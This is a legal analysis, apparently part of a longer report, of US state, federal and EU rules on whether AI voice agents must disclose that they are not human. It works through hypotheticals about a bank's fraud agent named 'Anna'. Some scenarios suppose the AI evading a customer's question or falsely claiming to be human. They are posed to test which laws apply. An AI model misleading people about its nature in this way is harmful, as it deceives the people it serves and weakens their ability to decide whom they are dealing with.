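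It is also arguable whether a fraud check is customer service. The Act covers chatbots that serve or support customers in matters "relating to the sale or delivery of goods or services", and protecting an account seems to be part of delivering it. But the Act counts only services that customers pay for, and excludes those that also have a free option. A bank that offers both a free basic account and a premium one might try to use this exclusion. The revenue threshold is a clearer limit. A debt collector with revenue of $50 million has no duties under AB 1609, even if its agent sounds human.

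### The right to a person and the dispute over AB 1609

AB 1609 requires both disclosure and a way to reach a human, a combination the accountability argument supports. During business hours, a large business must let customers ask for a human agent through ordinary commands, menus or spoken requests. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and all waits combined under an hour.

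These limits, unlike the duty to disclose, are qualified by "good faith." A business meets that standard by using commercially reasonable and practicable methods designed to comply, so a 40-minute wait isn't necessarily a violation.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, so the customer can't sue under it herself, and it doesn't compensate her for her landlord's late fee. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a court counted every undisclosed call separately, 1,000 calls could cost a bank as much as $9,995,000 ($5,000 + 999 × $10,000). Complying with AB 1609 also wouldn't release the bank from its duties under other laws.

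The Act exempts hospitals when their communications relate to providing, managing or being paid for health care, including follow-up care, discharge planning, appointments and billing. An earlier version exempted only nonprofit general acute care hospitals, but the final version exempts a wider range of licensed hospitals. The Act therefore doesn't cover a hospital's AI agent that calls a newly discharged patient about his medicines or his bill.

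The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that chatbots trap customers in scripted loops and that people can lose their health or income when they can't reach someone who understands the problem. The union also wanted to protect its members' jobs. The bill's author, Assemblymember Zbur, made a similar case for consumers. To support the consumer case, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an Ipsos paper in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 77% found customer service chatbots frustrating. These figures support access to a person more than disclosure, since people who complain about a chatbot usually know they are talking to one.

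Business groups objected mainly to the time limits. The March draft required a human within five minutes and no more than ten minutes of waiting in total. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that hurried staff would make mistakes. They gave the example of a caller who claims to be a dead customer's executor and wants to transfer a pension. An agent who skips a document check to save time may hand the money to a fraudster. The legislature addressed much of this objection by lengthening the limits and requiring only good faith.

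InternetWorks, another opponent, warned that offering a chatbot to a few users could oblige a company to provide human support to all users, including those of a free service. It said companies might respond by dropping useful AI tools and leaving customers with help pages and forums. The exclusion of services with a free option addresses part of this concern, but a company that charges all its customers could still find a chatbot more expensive than expected.

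Critics were much less hostile to disclosure itself. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) attacked the time limits but offered to help write provisions that kept the disclosure requirements. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require businesses to log their response times, so the attorney general would have to rely on customers' complaints. The enacted text doesn't require such a log either. Complaints are even less reliable for enforcing disclosure, because a customer who never learned that Anna was an AI won't know she has reason to complain, as she would after a long wait.

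### Answering the question in Utah

Unless they have already clearly disclosed that they use generative AI, Utah requires sellers in ordinary transactions to do so only if the consumer asks, according to DLA Piper's summary. The British government's study found that few people ask directly, so this rule doesn't help the customer in the original call.

The rule is more useful in the third variant, in which she asks and Anna evades the question. If the call counts as a consumer transaction, that evasion breaks the rule even though everything Anna says is true. The bank might argue that the call isn't a consumer transaction, because nobody is buying or selling anything during it.

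Utah has a stricter rule for state-regulated professionals who use generative AI in high-risk interactions with the people they serve. They must disclose it prominently at the start, even if no one asks. This makes sense where a patient or client might trust the voice as they would a licensed professional. The rule may not cover a hospital's follow-up call if no nurse or doctor takes part, since the hospital could argue that no professional was using the AI.

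Both rules depend on the technology as well as the situation. A scripted system like the Chinese debt collector may not count as generative AI, so its deployer could have a weaker duty to disclose, even if its voice were realistic enough to pass as human.

### Health calls and public services

California's health law, AB 3030, fills part of the gap that the hospital exemption leaves. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for contacting a human. The law exempts written messages that a licensed provider has reviewed, according to Orrick, but no one has time to review each reply during a live telephone call.

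This law would require the hospital's agent in the second variant to disclose that it is an AI, because symptoms and medicines are clinical information. The instructions for reaching a human matter as much as the disclaimer, because some patients who refuse to talk to an AI will talk to a nurse.

However, the two California laws may not cover a call from the same hospital about an unpaid bill. AB 3030 applies only to calls about clinical information, and AB 1609 exempts hospital billing. Neither law would then require the hospital to tell the patient that he is talking to an AI, even though his money is at stake and the agent may sound just as human.

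The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose when an AI system that interacts with patients plays a part in their care. They must do so no later than the day the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A hospital could therefore try to meet the duty with a form that the patient signs on admission. When an AI agent calls a week after discharge, the patient may have forgotten the form and may think the caller is a nurse.

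Several states also require public bodies to disclose AI, which matters for calls about benefits. California's state agencies must disclose generative AI when they use it to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits, and must explain how to reach a human employee. Orrick lists broader duties in Montana, where government bodies must disclose AI in any interface with the public, and in New Hampshire, where state agencies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. None of these duties requires proof that the voice is likely to mislead anyone.

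### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have come close to creating a general disclosure duty for high-stakes calls. As DLA Piper described it in January 2026, deployers would have had to disclose AI in consumer interactions that involved important decisions about education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. They would not have had to do so if the use of AI was obvious to a reasonable person.

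The disclosure duty in Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, after industry had long complained that the original was too complex. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit delays it.

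The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the earlier law and dropped its duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The bill instead requires notice that automated technology will materially influence a consequential decision about the consumer. A deployer can give that notice through a prominent public posting or a link close to the transaction. An applicant might therefore learn from a web page that software will help score her interview, without anyone telling her that the interviewer is also software.

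Anna's bank wouldn't have to give even this notice, because the law excludes technology used for fraud prevention, including identity checks. It also excludes technology used for customer service triage or only to communicate decisions. Most health care organisations only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and they can include it with their other notices about patients' rights.

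A separate law preserves something like the old duty. House Bill 26-1263, which Polis signed on 29 May 2026, requires operators of conversational AI services to tell users that they are interacting with AI, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). From January 2027, operators must do this at the start of a user's first conversation each day, at least every three hours during a long conversation, and whenever the user asks. But Orrick notes that the law excludes programs designed mainly to help with commerce or transactions, and those that businesses use for their own operations, so it probably doesn't cover a bank's fraud line.

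Connecticut has kept the older kind of disclosure duty for employment. Since October 2026, employers there must tell applicants when they are interacting with an AI system for making employment decisions, unless it would be obvious. An AI interviewer like the one in the Philippine experiment already makes this disclosure.

### The federal ban on deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices nationwide and doesn't mention bots. According to DLA Piper, this general standard requires a business to disclose a chatbot when consumers wouldn't expect one and its presence is material to their choice of a product or their conduct towards it. The Commission doesn't normally have to prove that the business meant to deceive. State consumer protection laws work the same way.

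This standard covers telephone calls whether or not they count as "online". It also makes the experiments on disclosure legally useful. The fall in loan sales after disclosure is strong evidence that the caller being a bot was material to those customers, while the freight experiment would help a prosecutor less.

There is no such evidence about fraud calls. Anna's customer probably didn't expect an AI, but she might have agreed to the freeze anyway. If the bank ran its own experiment and found that disclosure made customers hang up, it would have produced evidence that its silence was deceptive. A cautious bank might therefore avoid testing disclosure, and nobody would learn how customers react.

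The Commission also has no authority over banks, so a banking regulator would have to pursue Anna's bank for deception. Maine's law is simpler to apply because it doesn't require proof that the AI affected anyone's decision, but the general standard covers small firms that AB 1609 leaves out and states without a bot law.

### The free-speech objection

All of these statutes compel speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to AB 410 on this ground. It argued that requiring disclosure from all chatbots, rather than just malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. It added that rules about what chatbots say affect human speech because humans write the chatbots' code.

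The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo urged caution about bot disclosure laws in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They saw bots as a new medium that people can use to inform, entertain and criticise. They also worried that enforcing a disclosure law might force an anonymous person accused of being a bot to reveal her identity to prove she is human.

One reply is that an AI has no right to free speech. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster but accepts that restrictions on what an AI says can still violate people's rights. The committee also cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the link to human expression weakens as a system makes more of its own choices. A programmer who writes a fixed answer is plainly speaking through the machine, but it is less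 clear that anyone has chosen the words a language model generates.

This reply is awkward to combine with holding the bank responsible for what Anna says. Courts have treated a chatbot's statements as the company's own, and the bank chooses Anna's name, purpose and opening line. It is hard to treat Anna's words as the bank's when they mislead a customer but not when the state requires an added sentence.

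A better reply is that the state can require the disclosure even if the bank is the one speaking. The Supreme Court's leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost but didn't mention that they could owe litigation costs. Under that case, a state can require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. "I'm an AI assistant" is factual and takes a few seconds to say.

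Disclosure doesn't stop a lender from making its offer, though the lender could argue that losing most of its sales is an undue burden. If customers decline because of a true fact about the call, the state has more reason to think that silence was misleading them. This defence of disclosure requirements works best for laws like AB 1609 and Maine's, which apply to commerce and to agents that people could take for human. Limiting AB 410 to bots that could pass as human answered some of EFF's objection, but the bill still covered conversations unrelated to business.

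Political calls are a harder case because *Zauderer* concerned commercial advertising, and the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly. The BOT Act and New Jersey's law both cover elections. Orrick records that a federal court has blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, one broadly and one narrowly. Those laws restricted political content, and a bot disclosure doesn't, so the rulings don't settle whether a campaign's voice agent must identify itself. They do suggest that courts would scrutinize a law about political bots more closely than one about bots used by banks.

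### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could also override state disclosure laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Republicans in Congress have tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and a Trump administration executive order challenges state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to act against those laws, but it can't repeal them.

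The fight has centred on Colorado, where the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, reported in May that the Justice Department had moved to join the case. xAI relies on the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and particularly challenges the rules on algorithmic discrimination. The replacement law removed many of the disputed provisions, so EPIC thought that some or all of the claims might no longer matter.

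xAI's suit could still delay what remains of Colorado's requirements. At the request of both sides, the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The order doesn't affect Maine, New Jersey, Utah or California, and California enacted AB 1609 four months later despite the federal pressure.

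The Senate Judiciary Committee mentions a bill from two US senators that would require call centre agents to say immediately where they are and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request. The committee described such federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without passing something similar, the general ban on deception would remain, and customers would again depend on proof that the AI was unexpected and material.

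### The statutes applied to Anna

The table shows whether each law requires disclosure of the AI. It assumes that AB 1609 and the Colorado laws are in force, that the person on the line lives in the state concerned, that the bank's revenue is above $500 million, and that both agents use generative AI and disclose nothing.

| Law | Anna calls and the customer doesn't ask | The customer phones and Anna answers | A hospital's agent calls a patient | The customer asks and Anna evades |
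|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | Probably not: no sale, and not "online" | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| New Jersey | Probably not: no sale or advertisement | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Maine | Probably | Probably | Unclear whether the call is trade | Probably |
| California AB 1609 | Probably | Probably | No: hospitals are exempt | Probably, and the evasion may count as posing as human |
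| Utah | No | No | Perhaps, if a regulated professional is using the agent | Yes, if the call is a consumer transaction |
| California AB 3030 | No | No | Yes, with instructions for reaching a human | No |
| Texas health rule | No | No | Probably, but an earlier form may be enough | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No: fraud prevention is excluded | No | No, only a general notice about technology | No |
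| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Probably not: business use is excluded | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Federal and state bans on deception | Only if the AI is unexpected and material | The same, but an AI may be less unexpected | Only if the call is commercial and the AI is unexpected and material | A stronger case, because her question suggests that it matters to her |

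## American rules for artificial voices on the telephone

The state bot laws mostly began with websites, but a federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, has covered automated telephone calls since 1991. It limits whom a machine may call and requires the caller to name the organisation responsible. Neither rule requires the caller to tell the customer that Anna is an AI.

### When an artificial voice needs consent

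The Act prohibits calling a mobile phone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called, except for emergency calls and calls that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has exempted. Home landlines get less protection because the FCC has wider power to exempt calls to them. It may exempt non-commercial calls, and commercial calls that contain no unsolicited advertising and don't harm privacy. If an artificial-voice call includes advertising or telemarketing, the consent generally has to be in writing.

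The FCC has long held that people who give a business their phone number consent to calls about the matter they gave it for, unless they say otherwise. If Anna's customer gave her mobile number when she opened her account, she has probably consented to an automated call about a suspicious payment.

The caller must usually state at the start which business, person or other entity is responsible for the call, and give that entity's telephone number before the call ends. In a telemarketing call, the caller must also offer a way to opt out of future calls.

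The person called can sue without showing that she lost money. Plainstamp, a site that publishes model notices for businesses, gives the damages as $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. A bank that made 1,000 calls without consent could owe between $500,000 and $1.5 million. California's AB 1609, by contrast, leaves enforcement to public prosecutors.

### How the FCC brought AI voices under the Act

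The Act doesn't define an artificial voice. In 1991 the typical automated call played a recording, and a voice agent that listens and replies is in some ways more like a human telemarketer, who doesn't need this kind of consent. A deployer could have argued that the Act didn't apply to its agent. The FCC rejected that argument in a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law instead of making a new rule. The reasoning in the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) has four steps:

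1. The Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice.
2. A voice that AI generates is artificial because no person is speaking. This is so whether the software has cloned a real person's voice or made up a new one.
3. Having a human involved doesn't change this. The FCC had already ruled in 2020 that the Act covers "soundboard" calls, in which a live agent chooses recorded clips to play, and it applied the same reasoning to AI.
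4. A caller that uses an AI voice therefore needs consent and must follow the rules on identifying itself and offering an opt-out.

The FCC added that the Act has no exception for technology said to be equivalent to a live agent. The consent requirement therefore still applies to the bank, even if a voice agent like Anna makes the conversation more natural.

Nobody who commented on the FCC's earlier inquiry opposed these conclusions, and 26 state attorneys general had asked for them. The FCC released the ruling on 8 February 2024, and it took effect immediately. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* reports that the FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls,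 $6 million, and that the telephone company Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties concerned spoofing (displaying a false caller ID), not the failure to disclose that the voice was an AI.

The ruling may now count for less in court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act in private lawsuits. A bank could argue that a conversational agent isn't an artificial voice, but it would probably lose, because the ordinary meaning of "artificial" fits a synthetic voice well. A federal appeals court also said in 2023 that the term includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence".

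### Why consent to a call is not disclosure

The FCC thought that requiring consent would let people refuse AI calls or, if they accepted them, know to be cautious. The second expectation is optimistic, because a bank customer may have given the bank her number ten years ago, and if she thought about automated calls at all, she probably imagined a recorded reminder. The caller doesn't have to tell her during the call that the voice is artificial. Saying "This is Anna, calling from your bank" and giving a number to ring back would satisfy the rule on identity and leave her thinking that Anna is a person.

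Without consent or an exemption, the bank would violate the Act even if Anna's first words were "I'm an AI". With consent, it complies even if the customer never learns that Anna is an AI, because the Act protects people from unwanted calls, not misleading ones.

Someone who has mistaken an AI for a human will find it harder to enforce the Act, because her claim depends on the voice being artificial. The more convincing the voice, the less likely she is to know that she has a claim. Plainstamp's model notice would help because it includes the sentence "The voice in this call is artificially generated," but the FCC's rules don't require that sentence.

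The Act doesn't apply if the customer phones the bank and Anna answers, because it restricts only making or initiating calls, not the technology a business uses to answer them.

### The proposal to require disclosure

Six months after the ruling, the FCC proposed to fill part of this gap in a notice with the same title, numbered FCC 24-84. Any caller using an AI-generated voice would have to disclose this clearly at the beginning of each call. When asking people to consent to automated calls, businesses would also have to tell them that their consent may cover AI-generated calls.

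For outbound calls, the FCC's proposal would be simpler and broader than most of the state laws. It would apply regardless of whether the bank meant to deceive anyone, whether it was selling something, or whether a reasonable person would have been fooled. Anna would have to disclose before asking about the payment. The proposal leaves out inbound calls because the FCC didn't want to burden customer service systems already in wide use.

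In the Federal Register, the FCC asked whether people should give separate consent to AI calls, and whether businesses could keep relying on consents they already had. Large companies make many automated calls every day based on old consents, and asking millions of customers again would be expensive. Separate consent could also confuse people who thought they had refused AI calls and then received one. The FCC considered adding a special tone or icon to the spoken disclosure, or using one instead, and asked whether people should be able to refuse a company's AI calls while still receiving its other automated calls.

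Someone with a speech disability may use a synthetic voice to phone a friend, and that voice is artificial under the reasoning of the FCC's February ruling. The FCC proposed to exempt such callers from the consent and identification requirements. Their calls show that an AI voice doesn't always mean an AI is deciding what to say.

The US Chamber of Commerce warned that the risks of AI robocalls weren't yet fully understood and advised the FCC to keep watching the technology before making new rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. The case for waiting is weaker now that voice agents are common, although the FCC still lacks good evidence of how disclosure would affect useful calls such as Anna's.

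Comments closed in October 2024. As of December 2026, the FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal, so the disclosure duty has no legal force. The agency has since focused on other changes. Covington's (2025) summary of proposals from October 2025 covers caller ID, opt-outs and fraud alerts, but nothing on disclosing AI. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for views on making communications providers disclose when a foreign call centre is handling a call. Customers told the speaker's country might still not know whether the speaker is a person.

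Some of the 2025 proposals became rules on 25 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, explains that callers may now treat an opt-out from one category of informational call as applying only to that category. A customer can stop her bank's payment reminders and keep its fraud alerts. But this change doesn't let her refuse conversations with an AI while accepting recorded messages, an option the 2024 proposal raised.

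### California's rule for recorded messages

California's disclosure rule for artificial voices on the telephone applies to an older kind of call, in which a machine stores or generates telephone numbers, dials them and plays a recorded message. State law has long regulated these machines. Before the message plays, a live human voice must say who is calling and why, and ask whether the person agrees to hear it. Since January 2025, AB 2905 has also required the human to tell the person if the message uses an artificial voice, meaning one that AI has generated or significantly altered.

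This comes closer than anything in the federal rules to giving people a choice about whether to deal with a machine, and the choice comes at the right time, after they pick up and before the machine starts. But it would be an odd way to run a voice agent, since a deployer that had to put a human on every call would save much less money.

AB 2905 probably doesn't apply to Anna. The law concerns recorded messages, and Anna generates its replies during the call. The law also exempts machines that don't dial at random or in sequence and that a business uses only to send messages to people it already has a relationship with, such as a bank's own customers.

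### Campaign calls without consent

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, asked the FCC to let any caller use artificial voices, including AI ones, in non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without the recipient's prior consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the petition's conditions. A caller could ring each number at most three times in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list. None of these conditions would require callers to tell voters that the voice is an AI.

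The same conditions already apply to political calls to landlines, which the FCC exempted from the consent requirement in 1992. A campaign can therefore have an AI call someone's home landline without getting consent first.

Club for Growth argues that the current rules suppress political speech and that AI would help it talk to more voters and in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, wants political calls to get the treatment that the FCC "already gives wireless calls about package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments" (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

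McIntosh has a point that it is inconsistent to regulate calls about parcels more loosely than calls about elections. But equal treatment doesn't necessarily mean allowing more calls. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political callers complained that the Act let people make automated calls to collect government debts but not to discuss politics. The Supreme Court agreed that this was unconstitutional, but it struck down the exception for debts and left the ban on political calls in place. The FCC could likewise make its rules more equal by tightening the exemption for parcels.

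According to Shepardson's *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (2026), the group also objects to the word "robocall" because a human starts each call before an AI agent takes over. The FCC's soundboard reasoning seems to answer this objection. If the Act covers a call even when a live agent chooses every recorded clip, it should also cover one where a person only presses a button to dial. Shepardson attributes the description of "a perfunctory human being" pressing "send" to the group's petition, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) shows that it comes from a separate request by Joe Shields about mass text messages.

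Opponents doubted that the limits would protect anyone. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), the National Consumer Law Center objected that the three-call limit applies to each caller separately, so 20 campaigns and committees using their full allowance could call one voter 60 times in 30 days. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so a voter who opted out on 25 October could have kept getting calls through election day on 3 November. The Center also worried that a conversational AI, unlike a fixed recording, might invent facts or agree with whatever a voter said.

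Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that campaigns would use the technology deceptively when it could do the most harm. Laws against voter intimidation and some kinds of deception would still apply. But to prove that a call was deceptive, a regulator has to find out what was said, while proving that the caller lacked consent is much simpler. In 2020 two activists sent voters in majority-Black areas recorded calls with false warnings about voting by mail, and in 2023 the FCC fined them about $5.1 million for breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

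The FCC's consumer bureau asked for public comment within days of the petition. An agency spokesperson called this routine and said there were no plans to move towards an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The election passed with no sign of a ruling, so campaigns still need consent before using an AI voice to call a mobile phone.

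Some states regulate political AI through disclosure instead. According to EconoTimes, Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026 that require disclosure for certain AI-generated campaign communications. A law like Louisiana's addresses a different problem from the petition, which concerns consent. Voters who agreed to a campaign's calls could still mistake an AI for a volunteer, and disclosure doesn't prevent unwanted calls. If the FCC granted the petition, state disclosure laws would matter more, because voters might have no other way to learn that the caller was an AI.

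### Debt collectors and the caller's identity

Debt collectors have a second set of rules about identity. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids them to make calls "without meaningful disclosure of the caller's identity". In the first communication with a borrower, a collector must also say that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it gets for that purpose. These duties mainly bind companies that collect debts for others, so a bank that collects late payments from its own customers under its own name is usually exempt.

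A borrower could argue that "identity" includes being a machine. The word could mean that, and collectors have a reason to hide it, because borrowers in the Chinese field experiment paid less when a recognisable AI called. But courts have generally asked whether the borrower learned the collector's name and the purpose of the call. The federal regulation that implements the Act even lets a collector's employees use assumed names, if they do so consistently and the collector can identify the employee behind each name. If a human employee can use a false name, it is hard to see why an AI would break the rule merely by calling itself "Anna".

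A borrower who hears a false name still knows roughly what kind of caller he has, but one who mistakes an AI voice for a person does not. A separate ban on false or deceptive means of collecting a debt may therefore be more useful to him. If he asks whether the caller is human and the AI says yes, the collector has made a false statement while trying to get his money. His case is much weaker if he never asks.

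### Who else is listening

Some people have used wiretapping law, which was written to stop eavesdroppers, to challenge undisclosed AI. Federal law generally allows a call to be recorded if one party consents, and a bank can give that consent for its own calls. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. California also forbids outsiders from listening in on a call without the consent of all parties, and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

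In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's AI had listened to their conversations with human agents, transcribed them and suggested replies to the agents. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. She thought it plausible that Google was an outsider and not just a tool of the companies, because it could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models.

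*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* is closer to Anna. A customer phoned a Domino's restaurant to order pizza, and a voice assistant from ConverseNow answered. She alleged that ConverseNow intercepted and recorded the call without her consent. A judge in the same federal district let her claims proceed in August 2025.

Both decisions came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither shows that the companies broke the law. Other judges have used a test that is easier on vendors, which is whether the vendor actually used the conversations for itself.

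These suits can cover inbound calls, which the Telephone Consumer Protection Act doesn't. But they depend on who can use the recording, not on what the customer believes about the voice. If the bank built Anna itself and kept the calls on its own computers, there would be no outsider to sue, even if every customer thought Anna was human. If a provider supplied Anna and trained its models on the calls, a customer might have a claim even after Anna disclosed that it was an AI, because the customer wouldn't have agreed to let another company listen.

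### Three consents in Anna's call

The customer might give three different kinds of consent in one conversation, and American telephone law asks for only two of them.

| Consent | When Anna phones her | When she phones and Anna answers |
|---|---|---|
| To be called by an artificial voice | Required unless an exemption applies, and she probably gave it with her number | Not required |
| To be recorded or overheard | Hers is required in California and some other states | The same |
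| To deal with a machine | Not generally required | Not required |

A bank may not need a customer's consent to call her with an artificial voice about suspected fraud, because the FCC exempts certain fraud alerts to mobile phones. Before the November 2026 changes, a bank could send up to three alerts over three days about one suspicious event, as long as the customer didn't pay for them and they contained no marketing. The new rules loosen the restrictions on which of a customer's numbers the bank may use. The exemption makes sense for urgent warnings, but it means a customer who never agreed to artificial voices might get such a call. She would still hear the bank's name, but she wouldn't be told that the voice is AI.

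In the inbound variant, she often hears "This call may be recorded" before Anna speaks. If she stays on the line, a court may well treat that as consent to being recorded. But it isn't consent to talk to an AI, because companies played the same announcement for decades on calls answered by human staff. The familiar wording might even make her expect a person.

A hospital's agent may have even fewer duties when it calls a landline. In 2012 the FCC exempted recorded health calls to landlines from several requirements, including the duty to state who is responsible for the call, because federal health privacy law already protected patients. If the exemption also covers conversational agents, federal telephone rules wouldn't require the hospital's agent to name the hospital or disclose that it isn't a nurse. California's health law would still require a disclaimer for clinical information.

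If a customer asks Anna, the bank's AI assistant, whether it is a real person, the telephone rules don't require a truthful answer. That duty would have to come from the state bot laws and the general bans on deception. The bank could cover all three consents at the start of the call: "This is Anna, an AI assistant from your bank. We record these calls. Is it all right to go on, or would you like a person?"

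## The European duty under Article 50 of the AI Act

In the European Union, Anna would have to disclose at the start of the original call that it is an AI. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, has required this since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the provider of the voice agent, which may not be the bank. It doesn't depend on what the bank intended, whether the bank was selling anything, who placed the call or whether the customer asked.

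Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the official wording, as amended in July 2026. Under Article 50(1), a provider whose AI system is "intended to interact directly with natural persons" must design it so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI. This duty does not apply where the fact is obvious, or to certain systems used to fight crime. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and to come no later than the first interaction.

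The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain the detail on telephone calls. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but explained in a covering communication that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). It seems to have adopted them by November. Their download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), was last updated on 5 November and describes them as adopted, but it gives no adoption date and lists 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, without Romanian. The exact date matters little because the guidelines aren't binding and Article 50 applies with or without them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

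### Which calls the duty covers

The European Commission divides Article 50(1) into four elements, all of which must be present for the duty to apply. One is that the caller must be an AI system, which excludes simple automatic replies such as a traditional out-of-office email. A machine that plays a recorded appointment reminder would normally fall outside the duty too. The Chinese debt collector is probably an AI system, even though it replied from a script.

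The system must also be intended to interact, which means responding to what the person says or does. The Commission mentions the telephone and says that the AI may start the conversation. The duty therefore covers both the calls Anna places and the calls it answers, while the American telephone rules cover only the calls it places.

Article 50(1) applies only when a person interacts directly with an AI system. If a human agent takes the call and software suggests what to say, it doesn't apply, because the customer is talking to the agent. It also doesn't apply if an employee who is the customer's main contact properly reviews the AI's replies before sending them. Koko's peer-support service might have fallen outside Article 50(1) for this reason, since a helper could edit or reject each draft.

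But a deployer can't avoid disclosure just by making it possible for a human to step in. If one employee watches ten of Anna's calls on a screen, Anna is still the one talking to the customers. The same is true if a nurse reads a patient's answers after the hospital's agent hangs up.

An employee who reads the AI's replies aloud word for word seems to fall outside Article 50(1), because a person passes on the output. The article addresses only whether the customer knows she is speaking to an AI. She would be right that a human is speaking to her, but wrong to think that the human had considered her problem.

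The last element is that the other party must be a natural person, which includes an employee who answers for a company. The duty doesn't apply when two AI systems talk only to each other. Someone who has an AI agent phone a restaurant for purely private reasons has no duties as a deployer, but the agent's provider still has to build in disclosure. If the provider can't predict when the agent will reach a human, it should design the agent to disclose whenever a human is reasonably likely to be on the line. Google's first version of Duplex would now break this rule.

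### Why the duty falls on the provider

EU authorities enforce the AI Act through the system they use for checking products. The provider of a voice agent has to build in disclosure before putting the agent on the market, just as a toy manufacturer has to make a toy safe before selling it. The provider must also make sure the disclosure keeps working whoever deploys the agent. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if people in the EU use the agent's output, though incidental or unforeseeable use isn't enough on its own.

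Who counts as Anna's provider depends on how the bank got it. If the bank built Anna, or had a contractor build it and put it into service under the bank's own name, the bank is both the provider and the deployer. If the bank uses a vendor's finished product without modifying it, the vendor is the provider and the bank is only the deployer.

Many banks will fall between these cases. A bank might buy access to a vendor's platform, choose a voice, write instructions that begin "You are Anna from the fraud team", and connect the system to its customer records. The European Commission says that a company becomes a provider if it modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. It doesn't say whether adding a name and a page of instructions is enough to count as a modification. The bank could argue that it only filled in the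 vendor's settings, while the vendor could argue that the bank created Anna by writing the instructions.

The company that trained the language model inside Anna has no duty under Article 50 if it supplied only the model, because the article covers AI systems rather than models. The Commission encourages such companies to build disclosure into their models, much as Gausen and colleagues proposed.

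The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists the duties left to deployers. They must inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and label deep fakes and some published texts. The list doesn't include telling customers that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 doesn't affect other transparency duties that EU or national law places on deployers.

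### What Anna has to say

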